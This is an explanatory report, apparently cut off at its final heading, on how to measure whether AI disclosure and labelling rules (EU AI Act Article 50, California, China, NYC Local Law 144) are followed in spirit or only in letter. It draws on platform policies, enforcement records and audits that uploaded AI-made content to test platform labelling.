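# Measuring whether AI disclosure rules are followed in spirit or only in letter

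## What AI disclosure rules require and what it means to follow their spirit

AI disclosure rules are laws that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or when an image, video, recording or text was made by one. The European Union, China and California have such laws, most of them passed in 2024 or 2025. Regulators, researchers and journalists now check whether companies obey them. Counting notices is only a partial check, because a company can publish every notice the law requires and still leave the public no better informed.

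*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined four social media platforms in August 2026 and found that YouTube and Instagram place the labels identifying some kinds of AI content only in the post description, one or two clicks away. For example, someone could use an AI tool to make a photorealistic video of a flooded city street and post it as a YouTube Short. The label would be two taps away, so a viewer who scrolled on without opening the description would miss it and could think the flood was real. Whether anyone had broken a rule would depend on who posted the video and which law applied, and quite possibly nobody would have.

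### The European Union

The main European rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It assigns duties to the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and to the people or organisations that use them professionally (deployers). The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text, contains four disclosure duties and one standard for how to carry them out.

Paragraph 1 covers chatbots, voice assistants and other systems that people deal with directly. Providers must design them so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-made. Viewers can't see such a provenance signal, for example metadata or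 an invisible watermark, without software that reads it.

The next two duties fall on deployers. Paragraph 3 requires anyone using AI to infer people's emotions, or to sort people into categories from biometric data such as their faces, to tell the people exposed to it. Paragraph 4 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real things and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure may take a form that does not spoil the work. Paragraph 4 also requires deployers to disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. All four duties have exceptions for law enforcement.

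Paragraph 5 requires that people receive the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner", at the latest when they first meet the system or the content. Arguments about hidden labels depend mostly on that phrase, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Information is clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. It fails the standard if people can easily miss it in normal use, for instance under layers of menus or in the terms of use. A deepfake label must also reach people without requiring special tools or "dedicated actions". For chatbots, the Commission lists several notices that are not enough on their own, including a vague reference to an "assistant", a site-wide statement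 that "Services on this website use AI", and a technical remark that the system uses LLMs (large language models).

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty in paragraph 2, but got no extra time for their other duties under the article. The extension came from the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that the law firm Cooley reports entered into force on 27 July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and there is only a short enforcement record so far.

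Two further documents fill in the detail, and neither is binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the first, a voluntary code, on 10 June. Providers who sign it generally commit to two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the code uses two layers because the Commission and the AI Board of member states concluded that no single technique yet meets all the Act's requirements. Deployers who sign commit to a visible label at first exposure, and the Commission offers a standard icon for this. The Commission and the Board judged the code adequate in July, but Faegre Drinker stresses that signing is no safe harbour and that authorities can still investigate what a signatory does. The code does not cover chatbots or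 emotion recognition.

The second document is the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the guidelines' content but postponed their formal adoption, and therefore their application, until all the translations were ready. By 5 November the Commission had posted the other language versions alongside the English on the guidelines' web page. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a company may argue before it that the Commission has read "clear and distinguishable" too broadly.

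Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. It requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the systemic risks that their services create. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make realistic generated or manipulated content "distinguishable through prominent markings when presented on their online interfaces". This covers content made with any tool, including ordinary editing software. As Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, the measure is an option rather than a direct obligation, although the Commission has recommended it for elections.

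If the flood video's maker posted it for fun, Article 50 imposes no duty on that person, because the AI Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. YouTube is not a deployer, because it only hosts the clip. The company behind the AI tool had to add a machine-readable mark and may well have done so. The Digital Services Act refers to prominent markings, and a label behind two taps is plainly not prominent, but an authority would have to show that YouTube's measures as a whole fall short. If an insurance company had posted the same video as an advertisement, it would be a deployer and would have to label the deepfake. It could use YouTube's labelling tool, but on the Commission's reading only if the resulting label were clear and distinguishable.

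### California and China

California has separate laws for AI conversations and AI-generated content. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it is human, the operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it is not. The operator must also give users it knows are minors a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service.

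California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. This disclosure includes the provider's name and the time of creation. Providers must also give users the option of adding a visible disclosure. A provider can therefore meet this last duty even if every user declines and no viewer sees a label. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, set the Act's starting date as 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027.

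China's labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued in March 2025, took effect that September. They require visible or audible labels as well as implicit labels in the file's metadata, and an accompanying standard covers label size and position. They give platforms more responsibility than the EU's rules do. A platform must check uploaded files for an implicit label and add a visible notice if it finds one. If it finds none, but the user declares the content AI-made or the platform detects traces of generation, it must label the content as possibly or suspected to be AI-made. Under such a rule, YouTube would have to check the flood video and label it if there were signs of AI generation, whoever had posted it.

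### Letter and spirit

Complying with a disclosure rule in letter means doing what its wording requires, whether or not anyone learns anything from it. Complying in spirit means achieving the rule's purpose, which is that the people concerned know the information the disclosure is meant to convey.

The gap between following the letter of a rule and following its spirit is much older than AI. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, studied what she called creative compliance, which means using a rule's wording to escape its purpose without breaking it. Her best-known cases come from company accounts. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), by McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, describes how firms kept debt off their balance sheets by borrowing through vehicles that they controlled in substance but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. The accounts followed the rules, but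 investors who read them learned nothing about the debt. McBarnet and Whelan blamed formalism, meaning precise rules that officials and courts read literally, because a good adviser can see from a precise definition how to stay just outside it. Broad principles are harder to sidestep, but companies ask for certainty about them and authorities respond by adding detail.

Article 50 shows that pressure. Its "clear and distinguishable" standard is broad, and within two years of the Act's entry into force the Commission had added some fifty pages of explanation and examples. The examples help honest companies, but they also help a company that is looking for a nearly useless notice the examples don't cover.

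Purposive interpretation, which means reading a provision in light of its purpose, offers lawyers a partial remedy. The Court of Justice routinely considers a provision's objectives along with its wording and context, and the Commission does so several times in the guidelines. The Act defines a deepfake as resembling "existing" persons or things. Read literally, this would exempt a convincing video of a politician who does not exist. The Commission extends the word to people and events that could plausibly exist, because such content is just as deceptive. It applies the same reasoning to human involvement, so a chatbot company cannot avoid disclosure merely because an employee could step into the conversation, and a publisher cannot claim the editorial exception after only a spell-check.

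Readings like these bring the letter of a rule closer to its spirit, but they cannot close the gap, partly because the rule must also be fair to companies. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover is entitled to know in advance what it has to do, and "make sure that people know" is hard to follow without an agreed way to measure what people know. Creative compliance also implies a motive to evade the rule's purpose, and a disclosure can fail in spirit without one. YouTube, for example, may keep some labels in the description simply to leave the screen uncluttered. An auditor can observe that viewers missed the label, but can seldom tell why the company put it there.

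A deeper difficulty is that these rules have more than one purpose. The Commission lists many, from preventing fraud and impersonation to protecting democratic processes and personal autonomy, and these suggest at least three different tests of success.

One aim of disclosure rules is awareness. The duty on emotion recognition, for example, exists so that people know they are exposed to an intrusive system, and it is fulfilled once they know. Another aim is better decisions. The Commission explains the chatbot duty as a way to help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust", so the duty would fall short of this aim if a user knew the adviser was a machine and followed its bad advice anyway. The last aim is accountability. Machine-readable marks serve authorities, researchers, journalists and platforms as well as the public. A watermark that lets an investigator trace a fake to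 the tool that made it is useful even if no viewer ever learns the watermark is there.

Someone who cares mostly about accountability could reasonably call the flood video a success because the mark survived and the platform read it, but if the concern is people's decisions, it also matters whether viewers shared the clip as news. Defining spirit by what people know is a choice that falls between these positions. It has considerable support in the texts, which repeatedly mention informing people, and it avoids treating every unchanged decision as a failure of the label. For example, a viewer who learns that the flood is synthetic and keeps watching because the water looks impressive has been properly informed.

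### Six questions for an audit

An auditor can ask six questions about a disclosure, each more demanding than the last. Variations of the flood video show how an item can pass on one question and fail on the next.

1. Is there a disclosure? Yes. An auditor who extracts label data from the page's code will find one and can count the video as labelled.
2. Is it true? Yes, because the video is AI-made. The same label on genuine phone footage would pass the first question and fail here, and it might lead people to doubt a real flood.
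3. Can people perceive it? Not without two taps, so in its original form the video fails at this point. Prominence, meaning how easy a disclosure is to perceive given its size, contrast, position, duration and the steps needed to reach it, is a property of the design, and an auditor can measure it without asking a single viewer.
4. Do people notice it? Suppose YouTube moves the label onto the picture, in small type in a corner. Anyone who looks can now read it, but most eyes may be on the water. Repetition makes this worse, and the Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere.
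5. Do people understand it? A viewer sees the words "altered or synthetic" and takes them to mean a colour filter. The test is objective understanding, which means giving the right answer to a question that the label should let a person answer, such as whether a camera recorded this flood. Saying "yes, I understood the label" does not count.
6. Does it change a decision? The viewer understands, and then either sends the clip to relatives as a warning or does not.

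The letter of most disclosure rules covers the first three questions. The fifth determines whether the rules are followed in spirit, which is defined by what people know. The sixth matters to those who think the rules exist to improve decisions. It is the hardest to interpret because people would often have made the right decision without the disclosure.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 80% of the AI videos people watch carry a label, 95% of those labels are true, viewers can perceive half of the true ones without extra taps, they notice half of those, and they correctly understand 70% of the ones they notice. A true label then informs the viewer in 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 13%, of viewings. A platform could therefore truthfully report 80% coverage (the share of items needing a disclosure that carry one) while its labels informed viewers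 in only about one viewing in eight.

People can know that a video is synthetic without the label, since they may notice bent lamp posts or hear it from a friend. To show that the label informed viewers, researchers therefore have to compare what those viewers know with what similar viewers know after seeing the same video without a label.

### Four statistical terms

Audits rarely examine every item, and often rely on software or human judgement to classify items. Four measures describe the resulting uncertainty.

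A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the rate found in a sample. If an auditor draws 100 AI videos at random and finds labels on 60, the usual 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With labels on 600 out of 1,000, it narrows to between 57% and 63%. The calculation assumes a random sample, so the interval doesn't account for bias from a search that turned up unusual videos.

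Precision and recall measure the accuracy of an automated tool, such as a detector of AI-made images. The detector's precision is the share of the images it flags that are AI-made, and its recall is the share of all AI-made images that it flags. If a collection contains 200 AI-made images and the detector flags 100 images, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

Even trained people with a written codebook disagree fairly often about which posts the law expects someone to label. Rijsbosch and colleagues had pairs of experts classify social media posts using criteria drawn from the Commission's guidelines. The raters agreed on 79% to 98% of posts for the main categories, with kappas between 0.59 and 0.69. Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement,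 divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters each call 10% of posts deepfakes, they would agree on 82% of posts by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.56.

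## Company policies, public databases and enforcement records

The cheapest way to check compliance with a disclosure rule is to read the policies companies publish, the reports they file, and the authorities' records of complaints, removals and fines. These documents show what a company has promised and what a regulator has done, but not whether a label appeared on anyone's screen. Empty records are the hardest to interpret, because a regulator that reports no fines may oversee companies that obey the rule or may not have looked for violations.

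### What platforms promise

Most large social media platforms have written rules on AI content, but fewer than half have a policy on labelling it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, searched the policy pages, help centres and official blogs of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. They found explicit rules on AI content at 27 platforms and policies on disclosure or labelling at 18. Four of those 18 (LinkedIn, Pinterest, X and the pornography site XHamster) required nothing of users and only described how the platform itself detects and labels AI content. The other 14 had a rule or recommendation for users, but differed on what should trigger a disclosure.

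| What triggers a disclosure by the user | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Any AI-generated content | OnlyFans, Pixabay |
| Realistic content that could mislead viewers | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo, YouTube |
| A large AI contribution to a creative work | DeviantArt, Medium, Pixiv |
| AI content in political advertisements | Reddit |
| Nothing: the platform only encourages disclosure | Behance, Flickr |

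Only nine of the 40 platforms defined AI-generated content or a related term, and their definitions varied widely. TikTok's definition covered any image, video or audio generated or modified by machine learning. Pixiv, a site for illustrators, counted only works produced entirely or mostly by AI.

A platform can enforce its own labelling policy perfectly and still leave unlabelled much of the content that the EU's deepfake rules cover. If someone uses an AI tool to insert a well-known politician into a genuine photograph of a riot, the result is a deepfake under EU law. TikTok would require a label on it, but Pixiv probably would not, because most of the image came from a camera. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the platforms' rules in August 2026 and found that Instagram required creators to label photorealistic video and realistic audio but not still images, and that X had no labelling requirement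 for creators. Some policies also cover content that the law does not. Pixiv requires a label on an AI painting of a dragon, for example, while the EU's deepfake duty generally does not apply to creatures that could not exist.

The policies give less detail about what happens when a user ignores them. Gao and colleagues found that thirteen platforms indicated they would automatically label AI content they detected. Only five (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube) mentioned penalties for people who repeatedly fail to disclose. TikTok was the only platform that described a way for viewers to report undisclosed AI content, and it grouped those reports with harmful deepfakes and general misinformation. Only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal to people whose human-made work had wrongly received an AI label. Gao and colleagues warn that platforms may not act as their policies state.

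The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives detailed evidence of such a mismatch at Meta in its June 2025 decision *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*. The case concerned a two-minute audio clip, circulated on Facebook shortly before the region's October 2024 elections, in which two leading politicians supposedly discussed rigging the vote. Meta's policy provides for a "High Risk" label on realistic altered media that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. After consulting a news outlet and a partner organisation, Meta put that label on three posts containing the clip. It left the label off a fourth post with the same audio, from a media outlet with about four million followers. Two users had reported the fourth post, and Meta had closed both reports without human review.

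Meta explained that labelling every copy might also catch posts that debunked the clip. The Board found this unconvincing, partly because Meta had agreed in an earlier case to label all identical copies of manipulated media, and it called the failure to do so here "incoherent and unjustifiable". The Board's questions also revealed two facts that were not obvious from the public policy. Meta's automatic labelling at the time worked only on still images, so video and audio were labelled only if uploaders disclosed or staff intervened. Meta also did not translate its labels into Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook was available in that language and the clip had Sorani subtitles, so some voters may not have understood the labels on the three posts that had them.

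In March 2026, the Oversight Board similarly overturned Meta's decision to leave up another item without a "High Risk AI" label, and recommended a separate set of rules for AI-generated content (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*). Case files like these are valuable because Meta answers the Board's questions, which it doesn't have to do for outside researchers. However, the Board chooses cases for their importance, so two bad decisions by Meta can't show how often it gets labelling wrong.

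### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Calculating a rate would require records of every decision, and the EU has a public database that seems designed to supply them. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that moderates a user's content must send the user a "statement of reasons" and submit a copy to the DSA Transparency Database. An auditor might hope to use the database to count the posts each platform labelled as AI-made and track the number over time.

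Rijsbosch and colleagues tried this for Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube but could not do it, because the database gave them no way to filter these platforms' entries for labelling decisions. It does have a filter for "synthetic media", but only Instagram and X appeared to use that tag, and only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown. From January 2025 to September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's entries concerned content tagged as synthetic media. In 99.97% of those, Instagram had removed the content or demoted it (shown it to fewer people), so at most 0.03% could record a label alone.

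The same researchers found AI labels on many of the Instagram posts they collected, so the few entries in the database don't show that Instagram almost never labels AI content. Most labels probably don't generate entries. The statements exist mainly to tell users about restrictions on their content, and Meta told the Oversight Board that its AI labels neither demote a post nor remove it from recommendations. If Meta does not regard a label as a restriction, it may see no reason to file a statement about one.

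The database therefore records how Instagram punishes people for posting synthetic media, but contains almost nothing about how it informs people that media is synthetic. More complete records would help, but they still wouldn't show the total number of deepfakes on the platform. A platform that reported two million labels in a year might have labelled nearly all the deepfakes it hosted or only a small fraction, and nobody could tell which from its own files, because they can't include the deepfakes it failed to detect.

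### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much trouble a missing denominator can cause. The law concerns hiring software rather than AI labels, but like labeling rules, it requires companies to publish information that the public is supposed to use. It has applied since July 2023, and two outside investigations have examined how it works.

The law covers automated employment decision tools, programs that score, rank or sort job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

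The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. The city relied on applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and on employers to choose fairer software in response.

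Under the city's rules, an employer has to publish an audit of its software only if it relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same program differently, and only one would have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets these conditions.

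For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' required audit reports and candidate notices in October and November 2023. Searching as applicants would, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer on company websites and job boards. Across 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, so the share among all employers may be even lower.

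The researchers did not conclude from these numbers that employers were widely breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have sent its notice to applicants by email or post, which the law allows. It may also be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, have completed an audit and withheld it, or have put the documents where the students didn't find them. An outsider can't tell these situations apart or know whether the rule applied, so a missing document proves neither compliance nor violation. The researchers called this problem "null compliance."

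The compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only the 18 with audit reports did. The researchers emailed the employers to narrow the range, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York City. An applicant searching that employer's website could not tell it from a violator, although it may have done more to protect applicants from biased software than a company that posted its audit.

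The audits that employers published probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market score below that threshold. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold a bad ratio because it is useful evidence for anyone suing them for discrimination, and such a suit could cost far more than the city's fines. One employer had taken down an audit containing ratios below 0.8, though the researchers could not establish why.

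The published documents also did little for applicants. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages in search of a notice, or 19 in search of an audit. Only 31% of the documents they took for audit reports were audit reports, because employers' websites were full of similar-looking privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Some of the supposed notices were statements that the employer did *not* use automated tools. The researchers judged that none of the 13 distinct audit reports explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. They did not test this with applicants, but a table of selection rates with almost no commentary is unlikely to inform many people, so an employer could comply fully with the letter of the rules without meeting their spirit.

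The second investigation, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025, examined the city's own enforcement. The Comptroller's office audits public agencies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential instances. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by Timko and Schmidt from a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.

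The 17 are potential problems, not proven violations, and some companies may account for several, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, both reviews used the same documents, so the gap between their counts comes from the reviewers. The Comptroller found that the department had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. A count of violations depends heavily on how thoroughly the reviewers check, and a report of one violation in 32 companies may reflect the regulator's checklist more than the companies' compliance.

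The sample was also odd for an enforcement review. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union listing companies that had posted audits, so every company under review had complied at least in part. Neither the department's review nor the Comptroller's check of it covered employers that should have posted something and didn't, presumably the worst offenders.

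The city relied on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A few months before the audit appeared, Mayuga, who then led the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. Because so many test calls never reached the department, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were behaving well.

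Better call routing would fix only part of the problem, because people do not complain about violations they do not notice. A rejected applicant who was never told about the software has no reason to suspect that a notice was missing, and neither does someone who never learns that a customer-service agent was a chatbot. The more completely a company hides its use of AI, the fewer complaints it should expect, so complaint counts are an especially poor measure of compliance with disclosure rules.

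The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Its point about resources was fair, since Mayuga testified that the administration that passed the law had given the department no new money to make up for its lack of AI expertise. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors identified. Without that work, it will struggle to show that its view of compliance is right.

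WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how the department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. Even if that extends to hiring software, inspectors would have to learn how each employer weighs its software's scores before they could say whether the law applied.

Other American states are adopting similar notice duties. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that requires written notices but no bias audit. An employer must give notice when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an outsider who finds no notice will again need to know how much weight the employer gave the tool to tell whether one was required. Illinois has required employers to tell employees about AI in employment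 decisions since January 2026, but as of June it had postponed the rules on what the notice must contain and how to deliver it.

### Enforcement of AI-label rules so far

AI-label rules raise the same difficulty. Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article qualifies for Article 50's editorial exception, or whether the person who posted an unlabelled deepfake was acting professionally. An inspector with legal powers can ask, so official enforcement records could in principle settle these questions where outside researchers can't, but so far the records contain little that would help.

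China has been the most active in enforcing AI labelling rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China has run campaigns against AI misuse, including missing labels, and reports how many accounts it penalised and items it removed. The totals, thousands of accounts and hundreds of thousands of items, show that the authorities act on the rules, which most regulators cannot show. But the totals combine missing labels with other offences, such as rumours and impersonation, and the regulator does not compare them with an estimate of how much unlabelled AI content remained online. If removals doubled from one campaign to the next, the cause could be more violations, more inspectors or better detection software. Removing a fake video also does not tell people who already believed it that it was fake.

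No fine for breaching Article 50 is publicly known in the EU, which is unsurprising because the article began to apply only four months ago. National authorities may have opened inquiries or sent warnings without announcing them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has required notices and labels for generative AI since January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A lack of fines during that period is therefore no evidence about companies' conduct.

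India has required labels on synthetic content since February 2026. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. Courts would decide that case by case, so India may never produce a count of fines comparable with Europe's. No platform is publicly known to have lost its protection over a missing AI label.

New York State's rule on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose when the people in their advertisements are AI-generated but presented as human. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, but no advertiser is publicly known to have been penalized. Here too, viewers who mistake the performer for a human are the best placed to complain but the least likely to know that a disclosure is missing.

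None of these five authorities is known to have measured whether the public understands the labels it enforces. They count actions against companies and accounts, so a regulator could report a perfect enforcement record even if most viewers didn't know what the labels meant.

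## Uploading AI content of known origin to platforms

A platform's own records leave out the AI content it failed to detect. Auditors can avoid this problem by uploading AI content they made themselves. If a researcher generates an image, posts it and finds no label a day later, the platform has missed an image known to be AI-made. Journalists and academics have run several such tests since October 2025, and every test found large gaps in labeling.

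### How a test upload works

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the best-documented test. They asked ten popular AI tools for hyperrealistic images and videos of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only images or only videos, so the test produced nine images and eight videos.

The researchers then recorded which provenance signals each file carried. Some generators write a plain metadata field stating that AI made the file. Many attach Content Credentials, digitally signed metadata about a file's origin that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A few also put an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, into the picture itself. With four free checking tools, they found machine-readable signals in 15 of the 17 files. The other two, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark.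 An auditor needs this record to distinguish platforms that ignored a machine-readable signal from platforms that received a file without one.

The researchers posted the files publicly from an empty account with standard settings, so any label had to come from the platform. They waited 24 hours and noted which posts had a label. Where they could, they downloaded the files to see which signals had survived. They then deleted the posts so that few real users would see them.

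For example, an image from Adobe's generator carried Content Credentials that anyone could read with a free online tool. Instagram labelled the image, though apparently only in the post description, while TikTok and X did not label it.

### The audits of October 2025 and March 2026

The simplest test, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), used a single file. Reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video app Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its notice was in the description, where viewers had to click to find it, and read "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI. TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, but neither labelled this clip. A single clip is enough to show that a company isn't keeping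 a promise, but not to estimate how often it labels AI content.

That same month, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported a much larger audit. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve.

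Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, the only platform that had not improved since October, labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but for different reasons. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry whose metadata vocabulary many AI tools use, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, because it read Content Credentials and Meta's tool was writing only a plain IPTC metadata field. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex version of the credentials, so it recognised only the content from OpenAI and Meta. Each platform recognised content from two of the three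 generators, which gives 67% if the auditor used about the same number of files from each.

The overall rate from a test like this depends heavily on which files the auditor uploads. If Indicator had uploaded only OpenAI content, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100%, while LinkedIn would have scored zero with only Meta content. Rates for each generator are more informative. A representative overall rate would have to weight them by each generator's share of the platform's AI content, which no outsider knows. The upload device also affected the results in Indicator's audit, so a careful tester would post the same file from both a phone and a computer.

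### The September 2026 experiment

Rijsbosch and colleagues used more generators and added X, but left out LinkedIn and Pinterest. They posted all 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

Not all 36 labels were directly visible. The researchers' results table marks seven of them with a separate symbol. All seven are on Instagram or YouTube, the only two of the four platforms that put some labels only in the post description, so the symbol appears to mark labels that a viewer has to click to find. If so, 29 of the 59 uploads (49%) had a directly visible label.

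| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Apparently labelled in direct view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) | 8 (47%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) | 4 (50%) |
| All | 59 | 36 (61%) | 29 (49%) |

Instagram clearly ranks first when all labels count, but TikTok does when only directly visible ones count. Instagram and X are easy to compare because they received identical files. Instagram labelled seven files that X missed, and X labelled none that Instagram missed. If each platform had been equally likely to catch a file the other missed, all seven would have gone to the same platform only about 1 time in 64. But six of those seven labels were apparently in the description, and the two platforms differed by only one image in directly visible labels.

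Instagram had also changed a lot since March, when IPTC's analysis suggested that it did not read Content Credentials at all. In September it labelled all 11 files that carried verifiable credentials, so it had very probably begun reading them in between. The rise from 14% to 82% doesn't measure the improvement exactly, because the two audits used different files.

The 95% confidence interval for 36 out of 59 runs from about 48% to 72%, using Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. That range is too narrow, because the formula assumes 59 independent trials and the researchers had only 17 files, which they posted repeatedly. A file with a weak or unusual signal tends to go unlabelled wherever it is posted. The platforms labelled all seven uploads made with Google's Gemini, but only one of the seven made with Kling AI. A rough correction for this clustering by tool treats the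 59 uploads as equivalent to about 32 independent ones and widens the interval to between about 44% and 76%. The wider interval still assumes that the ten tools are a random sample of all AI tools, but the researchers picked widely used ones.

The uncertainty is much larger for single platforms. YouTube labeled five of eight videos, which is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 86%, so its apparent lead over TikTok could be due to chance.

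### Which signals survive posting

Downloading the file again, the last step of the test, shows whether the next person to handle it could still trace its origin. The Washington Post found that none of the eight platforms it tested kept the Content Credentials on the Sora clip or let users see them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues got a slightly better result eleven months later. They could download posts through the ordinary interface only on TikTok, on Instagram for videos and on X for images, and they retrieved the YouTube videos through the creator's own account. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can detect. This supports the EU code of practice's requirement for a watermark in addition to metadata. Only TikTok consistently added a new signal to the file to record the label it had applied. YouTube did so for some videos.

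A platform can read a file's credentials, label the post correctly and still discard the credentials, so their absence does not prove that the platform failed to label the post. The loss matters when someone downloads the file and posts it elsewhere, because the second platform may have no credentials to read. It also weakens accountability, because an investigator with the copy may be unable to tell which tool generated the content.

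### What the tests leave out

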